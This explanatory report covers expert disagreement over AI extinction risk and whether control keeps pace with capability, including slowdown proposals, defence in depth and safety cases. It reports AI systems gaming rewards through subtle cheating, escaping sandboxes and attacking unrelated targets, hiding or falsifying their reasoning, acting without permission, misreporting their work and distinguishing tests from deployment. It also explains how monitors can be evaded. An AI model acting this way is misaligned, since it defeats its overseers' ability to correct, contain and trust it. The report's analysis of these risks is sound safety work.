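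The concerned and sceptical groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which suggests that disagreement can survive a long and serious discussion. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the figures do not show how common either view is among experts.

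The participants differed on four main questions:

- how long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Of these, only the time AI takes to surpass people is purely a question of capability. The goals that AI systems develop are a matter of alignment, and society's response is a large part of control. More general differences in outlook underlay these questions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants often started from the fact that humans have driven less intelligent species to extinction.

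The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, then called ARC Evals, that AI systems had certain dangerous abilities, including the ability to avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning whether METR had found this would narrow a typical pair's disagreement only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving most of it in place.

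The groups were closer on broader outcomes. The median concerned participant put the chance of more than 60% of humanity dying within five years at 32%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%. For severe negative effects of AI on humanity over the next thousand years, the concerned group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, and about whether AI would wipe out humanity or do terrible but lesser damage.

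Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion by studying guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break the guests' arguments into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts and differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims.

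LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the state of the technology and consider human extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep AI manageable, while Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require flawless software and that there would be no second chance after a failure. This fits the previous section, where experts agreed more about current models than about the future. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, though, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be their real ones.

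Familiarity with safety research may also explain some of the disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students, most of them academics. Their answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People in the first cluster knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Learning about such arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry may also be more likely to study them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

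Despite this division, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. Some respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can deserve concern even if people exaggerate it.

### Who answered, and what they answered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. It published its fourth round in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, before the models and incidents of 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 people.

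The respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. Concern about extreme outcomes therefore extends well beyond safety campaigners, although these answers do not show how it has changed since 2024.

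Nonresponse could bias the result in either direction. Researchers who find the question silly may ignore the invitation. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round and thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. On the other hand, the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but this is weak evidence about the opinions of those who never replied.

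Risk estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in the earlier survey. People who attend a public event on existential risk are likely to be worried about it already, though the slightly different wording and advances in AI between the surveys may also have contributed to the gap. The answers of the 59 safety leaders may be skewed in a similar way, since most of them chose their careers because they took the danger seriously.

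At the other extreme, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (Intelligibberish, 2026) makes the claim in its title and attributes the figure to an article that Elizabeth Gibney wrote for Nature in April 2026. The figure almost certainly comes from a University College London (UCL) survey. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) explains that the UCL team asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Of the 3,718 responses analyzed, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use, the most common concern.

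The UCL question did not suggest extinction to people who had not thought of it, so the 3% figure is good evidence of what comes to mind first. It shows that most researchers give priority to other harms, but it is not a probability of catastrophe and does not show that the other 97% are unconcerned. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, but worries more about criminals using it next year, could be among the 97%. The result is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which about half of the respondents put the chance of an extreme outcome at 10% or more.

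### Why the numbers have no common scale

The surveys differ in the outcome, the deadline and the assumptions behind the estimate, as well as in who took part.

| Survey | Outcome or question | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, ninth wave | More than 10% of people die within five years, assuming rapid progress | 2100 | Median 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 answers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
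| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% |
| Opposing groups, 2023 | Extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | Medians 20% and 0.12% |
| UCL | What worries you most about AI? | None | 3.4% named existential risk |

LEAP and AI Impacts both have a median of 10%, but they count different outcomes. Only LEAP would count an AI-designed disease that killed 15% of humanity if the survivors recovered, and only AI Impacts would count AI systems permanently taking power without killing anyone. The LEAP figure also assumes rapid progress, while the AI Impacts figure includes respondents' doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive.

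Lowering the threshold for harm can greatly raise an estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the LEAP panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, compared with 1% to 5% for the far larger catastrophe by the same date. A report could therefore cite the same panel to show that experts consider an AI disaster either likely or very unlikely, depending on how it defines disaster.

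Respondents may also interpret the same words differently. One safety leader put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The answer format also affects estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the median member of the public put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5% when answering as a percentage. When the institute asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

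It is also unclear what a probability means for an event with no precedent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This differs from a 10% failure rate an engineer measures in repeated tests, so averaging experts' estimates does not produce a measured risk.

### What surveys have asked about control

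None of these surveys asked whether control is keeping pace with capability. Field came closest by asking respondents whether they agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Only 35% did. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average was 2.93 among academics, 2.71 in industry and 1.29 among safety researchers, though there were only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme. Because the statement says "always", a person could also disagree with it and still think that developers can shut down every current model.

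In the UCL survey, 4.0% of responses named alignment and control as the main worry, slightly more than named existential risk. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparably serious and permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought it was low, and some said that nobody knew enough to give an estimate. Because the question combined extinction with loss of control, the answers do not show which one the professors feared.

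News reports sometimes present survey estimates as the risk of losing control of AI, even when the survey question did not mention control. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* described the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey as the chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. The researchers had estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI however it came about, including through deliberate misuse of an obedient system.

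Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This does not show how confident they are that AI can be controlled, because people can support a slowdown even if they think disaster is unlikely. One sceptic in the 2023 project said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

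A study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland has a more useful design than the LEAP scenarios, which vary only capability, because it shows how much difference experts expect better safeguards to make. MIT Sloan reports that experts judged 24 risks under two assumptions: that current trends continue without further intervention, or that people adopt reasonable and cost-effective safeguards. With no further intervention, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These percentages are not comparable with LEAP's because the study's definition of catastrophe includes events that kill just over a million people.

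## The view that the gap is widening and development must slow or stop

In 2026, many of the people who build frontier models said publicly that control could fall behind capability, and some said it already had. Most of them want development to slow now or want the means to slow it. A smaller group wants companies to stop training more powerful models. Both groups give similar reasons for expecting the gap to widen, but they disagree about whether extra time would be enough to close it.

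### Why they expect the gap to widen

The argument begins with reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for breaking rules when that raises its score. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the obvious remedy of penalising cheating can backfire, because models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026.

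Developers can penalise only the cheating they detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 1 for passing a test, 0 for failing and −1 if a monitor catches it cheating. Honest work passes 40% of the time, so it averages 0.4. Crude cheating passes half the time and is caught the other half, so it averages 0 and training discourages it. Subtle cheating passes 90% of the time and is caught 10% of the time, so it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, twice as much as honest work. Training therefore favours subtle cheating, and the monitor records fewer violations, which the developers could mistake for progress.

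More capable models are also harder to check. One researcher told Mills that if companies build models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many existing safeguards will stop working. No program can verify that a long plan is safe in the way a computer can verify a proof that no mathematician understands. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* that even measuring capability is getting harder.

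The third step in the argument is that AI speeds up its own development. Suppose a company takes six months to build one model and 20% less time to build each successor than the one before. The sixth model takes just under two months and the tenth takes less than four weeks. A two-month safety review would fit easily into the time it takes to build the first model, but from the sixth model onwards the company would finish each new model before it had finished reviewing the last. This step assumes that AI speeds up safety work less than the rest of development. If both speed up equally, the review gets shorter too and still fits into the time it takes to build each model.

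Competition gives each company a reason not to wait, as another invented example shows. Two equal companies share a market worth 100. If both race or both wait, each gets 50, but if only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that races also raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, so each racer lowers both companies' expected payoffs by 10. The table shows one company's expected payoff.

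| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 50 | 10 |
| Company races | 70 | 30 |

Whatever its rival does, the company gets 20 more by racing than by waiting. But if both race, each gets 30, and if both wait, each gets 50. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described the real situation similarly, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The result depends on how bad the companies think a catastrophe would be. If each counts it as a loss of 4,000, waiting is better by 10 whatever the rival does. A company that sincerely fears human extinction should therefore wait, unless it thinks someone else will create the same danger anyway or that it can do the work more safely than its rivals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, says the company's staff reason this way, understanding the stakes but believing they must get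 there first because nobody else will act responsibly.

Competitive pressure also affects safety rules. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. She also reports that the researchers who tested GPT-6 Astra told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe, and that the company released it anyway. Yet OpenAI had earlier paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, so such pauses are possible even though competition discourages them.

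### From an open letter to a call to slow down

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that capability might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories included Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They came from nearly a dozen firms, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

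CNN's report *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) overstated what the open letter's signatories wanted. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter is a request to prepare for future coordination. Someone could sign it and still think the present pace is right.

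Coxon went further when he resigned on 8 September, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called their safety work inadequate for the pressure the companies are under, but not fake. Coxon also said that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

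Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were sincere. But he told the Wall Street Journal that no company could responsibly develop AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He feared that matters could be out of control by the end of 2027. The Hugging Face incident had made him more hopeful about agreements between American companies. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, as Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* reports.

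Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a personal judgement with no published calculation behind it. He also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one. That statement is stronger evidence than his estimate because he is in charge of the work. Hubinger rates the risk from existing models as low, so his warning is about future systems.

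A few days later, Amodei (2026) argued for an immediate slowdown in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no worse aligned swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not publish a calculation for that forecast either.

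In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do both, so researchers could use the time from a slowdown to learn from them. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

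- Each company gives outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This may require a waiver from competition law.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

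The third step is the hardest. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One intermediate level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on Cold War arms control. Compliance would be harder to verify than it is for missiles, which satellites can count, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions.

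Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, so he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The New Indian Express compares this with a mathematical model of a two-player race, from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the distance between the players, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. Both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will not. In the fourth case, which the newspaper thinks Amodei assumes, the leader pauses while its rival sprints to catch up. In the model, the rival stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, and restricting its chips does not change that belief. Sharing evidence about incidents might therefore do more to bring about an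 agreement than export controls.

Neither government welcomed the proposal. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two countries later agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much weaker step than limiting the speed of development.

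Also in September, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors at an increasing rate. Hinton and Bengio, both Turing Award winners, had warned about advanced AI for years. So the subject now occupies senior people inside the companies as well as their academic critics.

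### Claims about unreleased models

The most alarming claims concern models that outsiders cannot examine. On 24 November Mills reported in Axios that, according to more than two dozen unnamed sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it. They also said that researchers had found no technical solution, though some thought one was possible.

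The sources described a debate about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell only narrower products based on them. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would do less to prevent models from exceeding their instructions, since unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. Others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared executives would put profit first.

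An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and the company might slow down or hold models back, even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining for one recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the sources' account or confirmed its details.

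Mills published no test data, so readers cannot tell which models her sources meant, what the tests involved or how often containment failed. A model could be called difficult to contain if it slipped past a restriction once in 10,000 attempts or, much worse, in half of them. The report is good evidence that some well-placed people are alarmed, but readers cannot use it to estimate how large the gap is or how fast it is growing.

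### Slowing down or stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued that stopping or pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. He proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, undergo audits and host embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace at the frontier.

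The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants governments to agree on an international halt. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict this outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, with anything like current methods and understanding. Developers train a model until its behaviour looks right rather than writing its goals line by line, so they are unsure what it would pursue in circumstances that training never covered. Like Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would get no second chance after a failure.

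The two positions differ on whether present methods could ever control systems smarter than people. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic looks good to anyone who thinks the problems are hard but its approach could solve them, while the prospects for every company look grim to anyone who thinks the problems go well beyond that approach. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he criticises Amodei for asserting, without argument, that careful work can make the risks very small.

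A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose that if present methods can work, rushing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and pacing reduces it to 5%. If they cannot work, the risk is 90% either way. Someone who is 95% sure that the methods can work puts the risk at 23.5% with rushing and about 9% with pacing, so pacing removes most of the danger. For someone who is only 50% sure, pacing reduces the risk from 55% to 47.5%. That person has a much stronger reason to stop until somebody finds better methods.

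Amodei's main evidence is that today's models are good subjects for safety research. But a supporter of a halt can use his comparison with bacteria against him, since methods that work on today's models may not work on systems that can outwit the people testing them. Amodei could answer that without more capable models, researchers have fewer chances to learn how such models go wrong. Experiments on current models cannot settle this dispute, because it is about what will happen when models become more capable.

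Many people hold views between these positions. Christiano leads research on a theoretical alternative in case current methods fail completely. He thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would carry about a 50% chance of a takeover. He would probably slow development now, until the world has the security and governance to slow it more sharply later. Coxon's temporary ban would go further than Amodei's speed limits, but he could support it and still think the problem can be solved.

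A halt would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use of a data centre, and a country that secretly kept training could gain a large lead. Supporters accept these difficulties because they think the alternative is worse, a judgement that depends on how likely they think present methods are to fail.

### What company leaders stand to gain

Some critics doubt the warnings because of who is giving them. A chief executive who says a product could end the world is also advertising how powerful it is. Rules that slow the whole industry could protect the companies already in front. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* quotes Aidan Gomez, the founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who asks whether a few dominant firms should set safety standards for the world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says companies can slow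 down whenever they like and are really asking the state for protection from competition.

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Anthropic has since gone public. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express finds an answer in the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

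Amodei replies to Sacks that a collective slowdown could count as illegal collusion between competitors. That is a reason for companies to want a waiver before agreeing to slow down together, but it does not explain why any one of them must keep racing. Anthropic's conduct also gives critics some support. Nathan Calvin, who has criticised the company's approach to legislation, points out that it dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was low enough. Mowshowitz adds that a bill Anthropic drafted would have overridden so much state law that passing it might have been no better than passing nothing. Amodei defends the company by citing choices such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, which Mowshowitz agrees were costly.

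Self-interest is a weaker explanation for warnings from people who gave up their jobs. They may still have grievances or want attention, but they have less reason to advertise a former employer's products. Coxon left the industry and insists that his warning "is not a marketing stunt". In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he says that many executives soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned in protest. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction but thinks that the companies are careless even about more ordinary dangers.

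Karpf concludes that governments should not leave the industry to police itself. He accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. He objects that voluntary embedded evaluators lack the threat of serious penalties that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, can rely on. Amodei's November proposal for legislation partly answers this objection. If leaders' motives are suspect, that is a reason for outsiders to verify their claims and write the rules, but it is not evidence that the models are under control.

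### How representative the insiders are

Mills's sources chose to talk to a reporter, and worried employees have more reason to do that than content ones. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% were alarmed, that would still be 100 people, easily enough for two dozen sources. The report therefore cannot show what share of employees hold this view, though Mills says many do.

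Selection matters less for specific factual claims. Whether a particular model hid its reasoning in a test does not depend on how many of a source's colleagues are worried, and one honest witness who saw the results would be enough to establish it. But witnesses who are already alarmed may remember the worst cases or read bad intentions into an ambiguous result. Because the sources are unnamed, readers cannot judge whether they ran the tests or heard about them from someone else.

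This objection is weaker against the named warnings. Hubinger runs the relevant research at Anthropic, Robinson wrote safety reports at OpenAI, and some of the most senior scientists at competing companies signed the July letter. They are also self-selected, but they put their reputations behind what they said. The letter has by far the most support and makes the most modest claim, that there is a real risk of losing control and the world should have the tools to slow down. The claim that companies already have models they may be unable to contain comes from a couple of dozen people whose evidence remains inside the companies.

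## The view that control can be kept while development continues

Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills agree that the newest models are hard to control but believe the problem can be fixed. She does not report how they would fix it. Their employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published the fullest case for this view. Both companies warn about losing control of AI while continuing to train and release stronger models. They argue that development can continue as long as each model's safeguards are strong enough for what it can do.

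OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a rule of this kind. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risk from a system with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, before deploying it. A system with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, also needs safeguards during development. The weak point is the exception Rodriguez noticed, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without such safeguards.

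On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each capability threshold, starting with their ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. Unlike Amodei's speed limits, the proposal would let a company advance quickly if its safeguards improved quickly.

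Both companies say that some forms of AI autonomy should wait. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. Business Standard reports that Amodei defends greater autonomy for AI in driving, drug discovery and software development, but thinks autonomy may need to be restricted in alignment research and in systems that help build their successors.

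### Whether present models could escape control

The case for continuing development begins with the limits of today's models. Its best independent support is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* summarises the report's judgement that today's systems have begun to show some of the abilities needed for a loss of control but are not yet capable enough to cause one. The likelihood, nature and timing of the risk are "unusually ambiguous". AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were among the report's reviewers, but the independent writing team had full discretion over its content.

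"Loss of control" here must mean something more serious than an agent leaving its sandbox, since models had done that by the summer. Others use the phrase more loosely. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". He could be right about the incidents even if no existing model could permanently escape human control.

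The judgement is also ten months old. In February, Bengio and colleagues described coding agents as reliably completing some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came later, as did the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that the judgement is now wrong, but it was made without evidence from the newer models. Bengio and colleagues also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

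A model that is too weak to defeat its safeguards is fairly safe whatever its aims, but this argument holds only while models remain that weak. The companies intend to build stronger models, and they need another reason to be confident that those will be safe.

### How imperfect safeguards combine

The companies' main answer is defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can fail without causing disaster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes three that OpenAI uses: alignment makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful, security limits what it can reach, and monitoring detects what it does so that people can respond.

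The mix of safeguards changes over a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. The company now thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access. A deployed model needs wider access to be useful, so alignment and controls on the surrounding system must provide more of the protection.

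The arithmetic is attractive. Take three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action only once in 1,000. But suppose that one dangerous action in 20 is of a kind that beats all three, while each safeguard still misses 10% overall. Each then misses about 5.3% of the remaining actions, and the chance that all three fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

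This is about 50 times the earlier figure, though testing each safeguard separately would give the same result as before. AI safeguards could plausibly fail together, because a model skilled enough at hacking to leave a sandbox may also be able to interfere with the software that monitors it.

Developers can reduce this danger by using safeguards that do not all depend on the same thing. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on each research team to build its own off switch, but somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order.

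OpenAI has offered two pieces of evidence that they would notice, both reported in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When the company replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But the replay was an easy test, because OpenAI had designed the system after studying the same incident.

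The second case came in September, when a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. One safeguard failed and another worked, as the theory predicts. But this is a single success, and a list of detected escapes leaves out any that the monitors missed.

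### Repairing failures found in limited use

Supporters of continued development also argue that people learn to control strong models by working with them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's best example, an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The company first gave staff limited, monitored access. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

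OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it, which addresses the weakness of guardrails that check one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

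This is good evidence that using a model reveals problems that tests miss and that developers can fix some of them, but it is weaker evidence that the fixes are enough. OpenAI both designed the safeguards and judged the severity of what they missed, and the trial lasted only several weeks. The company published its account in July, the same month it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so fixing one model's behaviour in one setting had not secured its models elsewhere.

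Limited release can also miss rare failures. If a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. A million tasks after full release would produce about 100 cases. The developer could repair the fault after the first few if each did little damage, but a fix would come too late if the first one were catastrophic.

Robinson, who used to write OpenAI's safety reports, makes a similar objection. He thinks that fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act autonomously, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to have the redundant protections of nuclear power plants and busy airports. Such redundancy is also defence in depth, so he and OpenAI disagree about how much protection must be in place before a model runs.

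Developers can reply that testing sometimes stops a release. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September. In internal tests, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described withholding it as part of the normal course of business. The tests worked, but they also showed that a newer model can be worse aligned than the one before it, even at a company trying to improve alignment.

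### What a safety case must contain

A safety case gathers evidence of this kind into one argument that other people can examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to a particular context of use, so a case for an agent without network access would not cover the same agent once it had a company's passwords. Engineers have long used safety cases in other dangerous industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

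In a case for a training run, the developer might claim that the model is very unlikely to damage an outside computer. The developer could support this by arguing that the model rarely tries to leave its sandbox, that the sandbox stops most attempts, and that staff would halt an escaped model before it did harm. Each step needs its own evidence, such as behavioural tests, attacks on the sandbox by other strong models, and timed drills. The developer also has to address anything that might make that evidence misleading. For example, if the model could recognise the behavioural tests, the developer would have to show that the sandbox and the staff would be enough on their own.

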